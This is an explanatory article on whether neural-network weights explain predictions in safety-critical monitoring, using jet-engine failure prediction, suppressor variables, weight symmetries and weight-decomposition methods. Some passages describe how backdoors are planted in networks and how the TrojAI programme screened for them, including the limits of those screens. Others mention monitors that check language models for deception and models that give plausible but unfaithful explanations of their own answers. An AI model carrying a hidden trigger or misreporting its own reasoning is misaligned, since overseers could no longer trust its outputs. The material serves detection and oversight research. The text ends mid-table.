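# Can a Neural Network's Trained Weights Explain Its Predictions in Safety-Critical Monitoring, and What Are the Alternatives?

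## What is being explained, and what makes an explanation faithful

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an input into an output. Engineers and clinicians use neural networks to monitor aircraft engines, hospital patients and industrial plants. The network reads a stream of measurements and either raises an alarm or estimates the condition of what it monitors. In safety-critical monitoring, a missed or late alarm could kill someone or destroy equipment, and the people who must act on an alarm often need to know why the network raised it. The output is only a number, and what the network has learned is stored in thousands or millions of other numbers, none of which is labelled.

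Safety-critical monitoring covers two different arrangements. In the older one, a model monitors a physical system. Goebel, Saxena and colleagues, in *Prognostic Performance Metrics*, distinguish a fault, in which a component no longer meets its required specification, from a failure, in which it no longer does its job. The time left until failure is the component's remaining useful life. Such predictions are made in medicine, nuclear power, and the mechanical and electrical industries. In safety-critical uses, the "end of life" is often a safety margin that the component crosses while it still partly works. An early enough warning lets operators repair the component or mount a rescue.

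In the newer arrangement, a detector called a model monitor watches an AI system, for instance by checking a language model's internal activity for signs of deception. An engine operator uses a network as an instrument and mostly cares about the engine, whereas someone monitoring an AI system cares about the monitored network itself, because it might misbehave.

### How a network turns an input into a prediction

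A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, a layer computes h = φ(Wx + b), where x is the input list, W the table of weights, b the constants and φ the non-linear function. The results h are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input.

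During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with known answers over many examples and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every engine and every flight, but the network computes new activations for each input.

A toy case shows why this matters for explanation. Suppose a network has a single internal unit that reads a temperature and a pressure, both measured as distances from their usual values. The unit gives temperature a weight of 0.8 and pressure a weight of −0.5, and adds 0.1. The output layer then predicts 110 − 40h flight cycles of remaining life, where h is the unit's activation. An engine with a temperature of 1.0 and a pressure of −1.0 produces an activation of 1.4 and a prediction of 54 cycles. An engine with a temperature of −0.5 and a pressure of 0.6 produces a sum of −0.6, which the unit's non-linear function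 turns into zero, so the prediction is 110 cycles. The weights are the same for both engines, but a slightly higher temperature would not change the second engine's prediction, despite the weight of 0.8. Real networks contain many such units, and which ones are active in each layer depends on the layers before it.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, write the last step of a typical network as y = a + Σ π_d · h_d(x), where the coefficients π_d are the weights of the last layer and the features h_d(x) are activations. The weights can be read directly, but nobody chose what the features should represent. On this account, a network is hard to interpret more because of its features than because of the formula that combines them.

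The weights and the input together determine the output exactly, so in one sense the weights explain everything. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss a proposal by Erasmus and colleagues to explain a prediction by deducing it from the network's configuration, treated as a kind of law, and the input, treated as the particular circumstance. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network's configuration amounts to a law. They also point out that the most faithful account of a network is a complete description of it, which is too large for anyone to grasp, and that making the description graspable means leaving something out.

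### A network that predicts engine failure

C-MAPSS, the Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation, is a program that simulates a large turbofan, the kind of jet engine that airliners use. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) contains records from fleets of these simulated engines, and researchers use it widely as a benchmark. Each row is a snapshot from one flight cycle, with the engine's number, the cycle count, three operating settings and 21 noisy sensor readings. Every engine starts with an unknown but normal amount of wear, runs well at first, then develops a fault. The fault grows until the engine fails in the training data, but the test records stop before failure, and the task is to predict how many cycles remain. The simplest subset, FD001, has 100 training engines and 100 test engines, all flying in the same condition and with the same fault, a degrading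 high-pressure compressor.

In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues simulated engine failures by imposing losses of flow and efficiency that worsen exponentially, at rates drawn at random up to a limit. An engine counts as failed when its health index, the smallest of several operating margins, reaches zero. Because the damage is imposed, users of the benchmark can know for certain what went wrong in each engine, which is seldom possible with real fleets.

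In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train typical networks for predicting an engine's remaining useful life (RUL). Each network takes in at most 630 sensor readings from the engine's 30 most recent cycles and predicts the number of cycles left before failure. The researchers drop the sensors whose readings never change, rescale the rest and cap the target at 125 cycles, so a prediction near 125 means only that failure is not close.

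The benchmark's official score penalizes late warnings more than early ones. Let d be the predicted life minus the true life. The score adds e^(d/10) − 1 when the prediction is too long, which means a late warning, and e^(−d/13) − 1 when it is too short. A warning 20 cycles late adds about 6.4 points, while one 20 cycles early adds about 3.7. At 40 cycles, the penalties are about 54 and 21.

This asymmetry shaped competitors' predictions. Ramasso and Saxena's *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* describes winning entries in the 2008 competition that capped their estimates, one of them expressly to lower the risk of a late prediction. Part of the reason for a given output may therefore be the scoring rule or the cap, which examining the sensors would not reveal.

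### What people ask of an explanation

In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) write that an alert at the gate raises three questions: how long the engine can keep running, which of its modules is wearing out, and whether anyone may rely on the answer when deciding if the aircraft is fit to fly. The engine network outputs only an estimate of remaining life. Henry and colleagues note that the internal features of such networks also commonly track remaining life in general rather than the state of any particular part.

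A good answer to "Why this alarm?" identifies the readings that influenced that one prediction. "Which part should we inspect?" is a question about the engine, and its answer can be wrong even when the explanation of the prediction is right.

Whoever approves the network for use is concerned more broadly with how it behaves across many engines and whether it relies on a shortcut, such as engine age. Henry and colleagues withheld age from their model because, in a fleet where every engine runs to failure, age alone predicts remaining life rather well. A network given the age in cycles could score well without detecting wear, and its predictions would go wrong as soon as mechanics began to repair engines or retire them early.

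An explanation of a single alarm can show that the network relies on a pattern that looks fragile, but it cannot establish how the network will respond to engines unlike any in its training data. In the newer version of the benchmark that Henry and colleagues use, for example, every engine has at least one degrading component, none recovers and all fail, whereas most engines in working fleets have not failed. Goebel and colleagues observe that prediction methods rarely move from simulation or the laboratory to the field without losing some performance.

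### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) stresses that plausibility depends on the audience. Researchers can measure it by asking users. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Schuster and Boge add that clearly different cases should usually receive different explanations, a condition many definitions omit. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish stability under sensor noise from agreement between two networks that differ only in their random initialization.

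Each property can occur without the others. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they learn when to trust the model and do better at their task. The explanations are plausible when the answer is right, but they bear no relation to the model's computation and change with each random draw.

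An explanation can be stable without being informative. A program that marks the same sensor at the same cycle for every engine is unaffected by noise, but its output contains no information about the network and is of no use to the mechanic.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible or stable. Suppose a network bases its prediction on whichever of two readings is larger, and neither reading has any evident connection with the fault. If the readings are 2.00 and 1.99, the faithful explanation is the first reading. If noise raises the second to 2.01, the faithful explanation becomes the second reading, though the prediction hardly changes. An engineer would find both explanations odd, and a stability test would count the switch as a defect even though both explanations are accurate. Researchers who use instability to show that an explanation is unfaithful assume that a model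 makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the prediction assumption, and it does not always hold for neural networks.

An explanation can be true of the machine but unfaithful to the network, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out for explanations in general. In FD001, every fault is in the high-pressure compressor. A program that printed "the high-pressure compressor is degrading" beside every short-life prediction would be correct each time, and engineers would find it sensible. But it would print the same sentence even if the network read only engine age. This is dangerous in practice because the sentence would keep reassuring people after the shortcut of relying on age had stopped working.

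For the same reason, nobody can judge faithfulness by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject checking explanations against human-supplied correct answers, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should show the mistake. Lobet and Chiaromonte define faithfulness more broadly. Their four criteria include whether the explanation directly underlies the prediction and whether it picks out the relevant signal, which they check against a known correct answer. The narrower sense is safer for monitoring, because under the broader one an explanation would score lower for exposing a shortcut, when that should count as a success.

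The problem is worse when the AI system can write its own explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models tend to give plausible explanations of their answers, and that training on human feedback may make faithful ones less likely. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Each test depends on its own assumptions, and tests can give conflicting results, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

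It is unreasonable to expect a summary to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks and regions of the input. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly compares explanations to idealised scientific models, which are useful as long as their users know where they are inaccurate. That condition is hard to meet in monitoring, because the inputs that matter most are rare faults, which provide few examples for finding where an explanation is inaccurate.

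### From the network to the machine

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that having a faithful explanation of the engine network does not justify treating it as an explanation of the engine, even if the network predicts very well. They argue that neither better predictions nor better explanations would make this inference valid.

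Oh and Jin describe a chain in which a model approximates a phenomenon and an explanation approximates the model. Comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes tests its reliability, and comparing the explanation with the model tests the explanation's faithfulness. Neither comparison, they argue, uses information about the phenomenon's causal or mechanistic organisation, so claims about that organisation need other evidence.

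They work through three cases. In one, from DeGrave and colleagues (2021), networks detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanations presented the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lung, and telling them apart required outside knowledge.

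A shortcut is harder to detect when it holds in every population anyone can test. If staff always position sick patients differently, a network that detects posture and a network that detects disease will produce identical test records, however many patients the researchers add. To tell the networks apart, researchers have to intervene, for example by having everyone on a ward lie in the same position, and they can only design such a test if they already know where the correlation will break. Finally, Oh and Jin suppose a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Different internal workings can still produce the same behaviour, so a perfect description of the model may not describe the phenomenon.

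An explanation can be faithful to a network without identifying the physical fault. Henry and colleagues suggest that in steady cruise the simulated engine's controller holds fan speed constant, so wear in the low-pressure section shows up instead in fuel flow and in temperatures that other faults also affect. A network might predict failure accurately from fuel flow, and a faithful explanation would name fuel flow, even though the worn part could be the fan.

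One reply is to build causal knowledge into the network, so that its parts must correspond to the parts of the machine. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but observe that the knowledge then comes from the designer and not from the explanation. They apply the argument to circuit-level accounts of a network's internal workings as much as to scores for its inputs, because a more detailed account still describes only the network.

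The argument does not apply to prediction. Oh and Jin agree that a good track record can justify acting on a model's output, so an airline may reasonably remove an engine because of a reliable warning that nobody can explain. An explanation can add a hypothesis about the cause, provided that the hypothesis fits what engineers already know or that someone can test it. Testing is easier in maintenance, because a mechanic can open the engine and look. With a patient, or a plant that cannot stop, the check may be slow or impossible.

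When the system being monitored is itself a neural network, a faithful account of the network's computation is also an account of the system being monitored. But if a separate detector does the monitoring, an explanation of why it fired describes the detector and doesn't establish whether the monitored model was deceiving anyone.

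## Reading the weights of an ordinary network

The weights are the obvious place to look for an explanation, since anyone with a copy of the network can inspect them. The easiest test of how much they reveal is a linear model, which has no hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a single weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) identifies this one-to-one match between inputs and weights as the main reason people regard linear models as interpretable.

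### A large weight on a sensor unrelated to the fault

Suppose an engine has two temperature sensors. The exhaust sensor reads higher when the engine is faulty, but its reading also varies with the weather. The air sensor measures only the weather. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest form of this case. One input is s + d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance, and the other input is d alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. Someone who judged importance by the size of the weights would conclude that both sensors detect the fault equally well, although the air sensor alone carries no information about it. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another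 input.

Real sensors rarely share exactly the same disturbance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, analyse a noisier case, which fits the two temperature sensors. Let Z be +1 for a faulty engine and −1 for a healthy one, with both equally likely. Measured as distances from their averages, the readings are:

x₁ = Z + h₁ (exhaust sensor)

x₂ = h₂ (air sensor)

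The disturbances h₁ and h₂ are normally distributed, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weights can be derived in four steps.

1. The covariance of the disturbances is their correlation times their standard deviations: 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.506.
2. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the air reading gives 0.506 / 0.5 ≈ 1.012. When the air sensor reads 1, the weather has therefore raised the exhaust reading by about 1.012 on average.
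3. Subtracting that estimate leaves x₁ − 1.012x₂, so the weights are 1 and −1.012.
4. With the alarm threshold at zero, only the ratio of the weights matters. Dividing both by √(1² + 1.012²) ≈ 1.423, so that their squares add up to one, gives 0.70 for the exhaust sensor and −0.71 for the air sensor.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the general rule, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where Σ is the table of variances and covariances within each class and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average readings of the two classes. Here the averages differ by 2 for the exhaust sensor and by 0 for the air sensor. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ mixes these two differences, so the air sensor gets a weight even though its average is the same in both classes.

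Correcting with the air sensor reduces the variance of the disturbance from 0.8 to 0.288, and the share of engines that the model misclassifies falls from about 13% to 3%. Air temperature is the same, on average, for faulty and healthy engines, but an engineer who saw a weight of −0.71 might conclude that cold air is a sign of a fault, or even that the air sensor is the better detector.

Suppressors occur in medicine too. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model gives sex a weight to correct for this difference, and a clinician might wrongly infer from that weight that sex affects the risk of disease.

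Price and colleagues made this kind of inference when they trained a model to distinguish young adults with and without a history of childhood maltreatment, and concluded from its weights that maltreatment is associated with alterations in several brain regions. Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021) objected in a published reply, *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models*, that the model's inputs also included socioeconomic status, psychiatric symptoms, age and scanning site. Training sets all the weights jointly, so adding one input can change every other weight, and a brain region with no link to maltreatment may receive a large weight because it accounts for errors in other inputs. Winter and colleagues recommend training a model on the brain measurements alone and comparing its performance. In the engine example, this comparison would show that the air sensor is not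 predictive by itself, because a model with only that sensor would do no better than chance.

### Why the data must accompany the weights

The same weights would mean something else if the disturbances were independent. The air sensor could not then be used to correct the exhaust sensor, and the best weight for each sensor would be proportional to the difference between its faulty and healthy averages, divided by its variance. The air sensor's weight could be −0.71 only if its average reading were lower in faulty engines. Multiplying each weight by its sensor's variance gives differences in the ratio 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 to −0.71 × 0.5 = −0.36. Both sensors would therefore provide evidence of the fault. An engineer cannot tell from the two weights alone which case applies.

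A short calculation on the input data can separate the two cases. Wilming and colleagues compute the activation pattern, which is the covariance of each input with the model's output, by multiplying the weights by the covariance table of the inputs. The exhaust reading has a variance of 1.8, of which 1 comes from the fault. Its entry in the pattern is 0.70 × 1.8 − 0.71 × 0.506 ≈ 0.91. The entry for the air sensor is 0.70 × 0.506 − 0.71 × 0.5, which is zero when the weights are not rounded. An operator who buys a network without its training data or a representative sample cannot make this correction.

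*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* sets two conditions for giving weights a physical meaning. Retraining the model on a new sample should produce similar weights, and their signs and sizes should make physical sense, so that similar inputs do not receive large weights of opposite sign. Given enough data, the weights for the two temperature sensors would meet the first condition but not the second. An engineer therefore should not interpret them physically, but this doesn't mean that the model is faulty, since these are the best weights available.

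Simpler models still have this problem. Haufe and colleagues note that a model with few non-zero weights leaves fewer inputs to investigate, but any remaining input may still be a suppressor. Many popular attribution methods have the problem too, some because their scores reduce to the weights in a linear model.

### Which questions the weights do answer

Defenders of linear models can reply that the weights describe the function correctly. If the air reading rises by 0.1 and the exhaust reading stays the same, the model's total falls by 0.071. This is true of the model however air temperature relates to the fault.

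It is also a useful one in safety work. If the air sensor sticks at 1.5, roughly two standard deviations above its average, the model will raise an alarm only when the exhaust reading exceeds about 1.52, and it will miss about 72% of faults instead of 3%. An engineer could foresee this danger from the weight of −0.71, but not from the activation pattern, which is zero for the air sensor. A real change in the weather has much less effect, because it moves both readings and the model largely cancels it.

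*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. The paper compares two versions of a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. For a linear model, the version true to the model scores each input by its weight times its difference from its average. The version true to the data also spreads credit among correlated inputs, including some that the model never uses.

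Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of score on a model of loan defaults. They reset each applicant's highest-scoring inputs to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with scores that were true to the model, because scores that are true to the data can credit inputs the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the scores that were true to the data recovered more of the 40. The choice of score therefore depends on whether the user wants to understand the model, as a rejected loan applicant does, or the process behind the data, as a biologist does.

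In monitoring, the weights can therefore help engineers work out what would change an output and which sensors an alarm depends on, but the weights alone cannot show which part to inspect. Haufe and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for audits of discrimination. A non-zero weight on sex or race may mean that a hiring model exploits the attribute, or that it subtracts the attribute's influence from another input.

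A suppressor is still informative, however. *cc-Shapley* (2026) stresses that inputs can carry information in combination that none of them carries alone. For an engine whose exhaust reading is 0.5, the probability of a fault is about 97% if the air sensor reads 0 and about 10% if it reads 0.8. A mechanic who asks why one engine set off the alarm and another did not may therefore need to know the air temperature, but the explanation should present it as a correction to the exhaust reading, not as a symptom of a fault.

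### Different weights, same function

Weights are harder to interpret in a network with hidden layers because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, whereas changing a weight in a linear model with a fixed scale changes the function.

Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and two weights. The hidden unit multiplies the input by 2 and replaces negative results with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The output layer multiplies the result by 3. An input of 5 becomes 10 and then 30, and an input of −5 becomes 0. With weights of 20 and 0.3 instead, an input of 5 becomes 100 and then 30, and an input of −5 still becomes 0. The two networks give the same output for every input, but someone who ranked hidden units by their incoming weights would consider this unit ten times as important in the second network.

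*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and its constant by any positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the network's function unchanged. This depends on the activation function having the property σ(αz) = ασ(z). ReLU has this property, but according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), smooth alternatives such as sigmoid and tanh do not. Reordering hidden units preserves the function with any of these activations, because the next layer receives the same sum when two units swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings.

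These symmetries can make comparisons between networks misleading, but analysts can account for them. In the example, the product of the two weights is 6 in both networks. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) proposes normalising the weights before comparing them to reduce the ambiguity. For instance, an analyst could scale every unit so that its incoming weights have the same overall size.

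Networks that are equally accurate on the training data can compute different functions. Suppose two thermometers, A and B, always agree in that data. One model may give A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, while another gives them weights of 5 and −4. Their predictions on the training data are identical, so accuracy there gives no reason to prefer either model. But if thermometer A alone drifts upwards by one degree, the first model's output rises by 1 and the second's by 5.

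Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. A theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) concerns a related case, in which one model is a simplified explanation of another. The two may have nearly the same error on the training data, but a modest shift towards inputs that were rare in training can expose the simplified model's mistakes. Oh and Jin note that even when designers match a network's parts to those of a machine, the network can still carry out each step in any way that fits the data.

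An engineer can still study the particular network installed on the engine. But a pattern in its weights may be an accident of one training run, so the engineer should look for it in several retrained networks before treating it as a fact about engines.

### Superposition

A single weight is also hard to interpret, because a layer can carry information about more things than it has units by representing each thing with a combination of units instead of its own unit. Researchers call this superposition.

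A layer of two numbers can represent three kinds of fault. For example, fault A could produce the pair (1, 0), fault B the pair (−0.5, 0.87) and fault C the pair (−0.5, −0.87). A detector for fault A takes the first number and replaces negative values with zero, so it outputs 1 for fault A and 0 for B or C. Similar combinations of the two numbers detect B and C. This works if faults occur one at a time, but if A and B occur together, the detectors for A and B each output only 0.5. Every weight leading into the first number affects the detection of all three faults, so no single label describes what that weight does.

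Superposition also produces large weights that serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), by Turner, Wu and Batson of the AI company Anthropic, describes one such weight. The model predicts the next token, a word or word fragment, from a vocabulary of 4,096. All information about tokens passes through a channel only 256 numbers wide, so the tokens have to share it. The researchers multiplied the model's tables of weights together to calculate the direct effect of each input token on each possible next token. They call these products virtual weights.

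The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which "E" follows the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight influences the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It seldom does so, because other parts of the model outweigh it. Its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from the same token. Turner and colleagues attribute such interference weights to the narrow channel, since there would have been no benefit in making this weight large if training could have set each virtual weight separately.

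The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to its effect. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights correspond to the characters one would expect. For another feature, the largest positive weights came from a token's position in the text, but an opposing path through the model almost exactly cancelled them, much as the air sensor cancels the weather. To distinguish these cases, the researchers had to run the model on large amounts of text and measure what each weight did. By pruning the weights with the least measured effect, they could remove 70% of the virtual weights with almost no loss of accuracy. That still left far more weights to interpret than the original model contained, because the expansion had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million.

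### A test of single weights

Instead of judging a weight by its size, one can remove it and observe where the model's predictions change. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) automates this test and applies it to four language models. Two are weight-sparse, meaning that training forced almost all of their weights to zero. The first of these writes Python code and comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Drori trained the second on simple stories. The third model is a dense counterpart to Drori's, with the same architecture but no sparsity constraint. The fourth is Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model trained on general text.

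The test sets one weight to zero and compares the model's predictions with and without it at every position in a body of text. It then passes the positions where the weight matters most, with eight tokens on either side, to a larger language model, which writes short Python functions meant to pick out such positions. One function, for example, returns true wherever the current token is "import" or "from". The test generates 100 candidate functions for each weight and keeps the best.

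To score a candidate f, the researchers use cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Let CE₀ be the cross-entropy of the intact model and ΔCE the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. CE_f is the cross-entropy when the weight is restored only where f is true, and CE_¬f when it is restored only where f is false. Then:

recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse(f) = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / ΔCE

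score(f) = the smaller of recovery(f) and 1 − inverse(f)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the cross-entropy from 3.0000 to 3.0010. Restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the cross-entropy to 3.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the cross-entropy only to 3.0008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. A description must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which rules out claims that the weight matters everywhere. With this limit, a description that applied to random positions would have an expected score of at most 0.5.

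A description might fit only the text it was based on, so the researchers rescored each one on text that the larger model had not seen, first on a single slice and then on ten more. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score over the ten slices passes the threshold and is reliably above the score expected of an uninterpretable weight. All the rates are shares of the non-zero weights that the researchers sampled.

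| Model | Original text | One new slice | Robust rate, ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Drori's story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Drori's story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Gao and colleagues' code model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range, saying that 12 to 31% of the weights in a sparse model have a short description of what they are for. This range matches none of the columns, and the paper does not explain it. Both ends fall between the one-slice and robust rates for the two sparse models, so they may come from a rule of intermediate strictness. The abstract of an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported the one-slice rates, which are 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 20 to 30%,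 but only for sparse weights with a large effect on the predictions. The robust rates are the safest to quote because they depend least on a lucky choice of text.

Very few weights in ordinary networks gave a robust result, about one in 250 in Pythia-70m and one in 67 in the dense story model. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training text. Between them, sparsity raised the rate more than sixfold. The dense models' scores were also less stable. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the text changed, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

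The exact percentages depend on the method. Replacing the larger language model with another changed some rates by as much as 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Scores also depend on which tokens the descriptions can refer to. One weight in the code model helps determine whether a quotation mark should close. Its best score was −0.98 when descriptions could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when they could also refer to earlier tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

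Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because its description identifies when the weight matters but not what it computes. The researchers also did not test whether the descriptions still hold after a distribution shift. An engine network would need descriptions in terms of sensor readings over time, and the Python functions about neighbouring tokens could not readily be used for this.

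### Screening weights for planted faults

Weights can be useful even when they don't explain a network's predictions. An attacker who supplies or tampers with a network can plant a trojan, or backdoor, which leaves the network working normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the programme's final results.

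Some methods examine only the weights and never run the network. A program calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values. The singular values measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. A classifier then learns which combinations of figures suggest a backdoor from many networks, some clean and some with known backdoors. Reordering the hidden units does not change these figures, and other teams in the programme sorted the weights so that the order would not matter. Rescaling is harder to handle because it can change the largest weight or the average in a ReLU network without changing what the network does.

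The programme scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen backdoored network above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One team's method, which used statistics of the weights, scored 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors and one round on networks trained by trial and error, and 0.95 on language tasks. It scored only 0.75 on networks that locate objects in images and 0.72 in a third malware round. It made some of its errors with high confidence. Most rounds took less than an hour of computing.

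Performance also declined as networks grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network with an easy task has many spare weights, so an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes that resemble ordinary variation. This kind of screen cannot prove that a network is free of backdoors, because it recognises only patterns similar to those in its training examples.

The need for examples may be the greater obstacle for an engine operator, who is likely to have one network and no clean and sabotaged versions to compare it with. A suspicious score also doesn't identify the trigger or the inputs on which the network would fail. The TrojAI teams looked for these using trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. This requires much more computing but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on the larger networks.

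## Breaking weights into parts that can be read

A single weight in an ordinary network rarely means anything by itself, so researchers have looked for units that are easier to interpret. One approach regroups the weights of a trained network into parts that each do a small job. Another trains the network from the start with so few connections that a person can follow them. Most of this work concerns language models, partly because anyone can read the passages where a part matters.

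### Splitting a table of weights

Suppose a layer with two units reads an engine's temperature and vibration, both measured as distances from their usual values. Its table of weights is W = [3 1; 1 3], where the semicolon separates the rows. If both readings are 1, the two units receive sums of 4 and 4. If the temperature is 1 and the vibration −1, they receive 2 and −2. The same table is also the sum of two others:

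[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

For the first engine, the first piece produces 4 and 4, and the second produces zeros. For the second engine, the second piece produces the entire output. The first piece therefore responds when the readings rise together, and the second responds when they differ. None of the four original weights shows this on its own.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, UVᵀ. It computes a single weighted sum of the inputs, using the weights in V, and multiplies a fixed pattern of outputs, U, by that sum. In the second piece, V gives temperature minus vibration and U points along (1, −1).

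The table can be split in many other ways. Dividing it by column gives [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3], which also sums to the table, but both pieces matter for both engines. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets out four criteria for a good split and a training procedure meant to meet them together, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The core team works at Goodfire, an AI startup.

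- The pieces sum to the original weights. A leftover piece holds whatever the others miss, and training pushes it towards zero.
- The set of pieces in use is minimal. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary), and training penalises the total.
- The split is mechanistically faithful, so any selection of pieces that includes the important ones reproduces the network's output.
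- Each piece is simple. Its rank is limited to one, and a further penalty on pieces that matter often discourages training from merging unrelated jobs.

The third criterion is the hardest to meet. For each input, VPD replaces the weights with W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ, where the multiplier m_c can take any value between the piece's estimated importance and 1. An important piece stays whole, while an unimportant one may be kept, shrunk or removed. The leftover piece always counts as unimportant. VPD tries some multipliers at random and searches for others that change the output most, and it trains the pieces so that the output changes little in either case.

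Testing combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose someone added the pieces [5 0; 0 0] and [−5 0; 0 0] to the engine example. Removing both changes nothing, so they would pass a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together. But removing only the first changes the first engine's first sum from 4 to −1. VPD would count both pieces as important, and its penalty on importance discourages such pairs during training.

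The same requirement rules out a more serious kind of false decomposition, one with an invented piece for every training example, where only that piece is marked as important when the example appears. This decomposition would reproduce every output, but it would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. It fails the requirement because the output would no longer match the network's when the other invented pieces were switched on in arbitrary combinations.

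Newer work builds on two earlier methods. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used components that were each as large as the whole network, so it needed a lot of computing resources. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced rank-one components and tested them only by removing them at random. Both methods worked mainly on toy models, for which researchers knew the correct decomposition.

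### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices into pieces, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. The procedure allowed up to 38,912 pieces and used 9,972. On average, 205 of those used, or about 2%, mattered at any one position in a text.

The researchers then ran the model on the pieces and measured its cross-entropy, where lower is better. They also found the point in training when the original model had the same score.

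| Pieces in use | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
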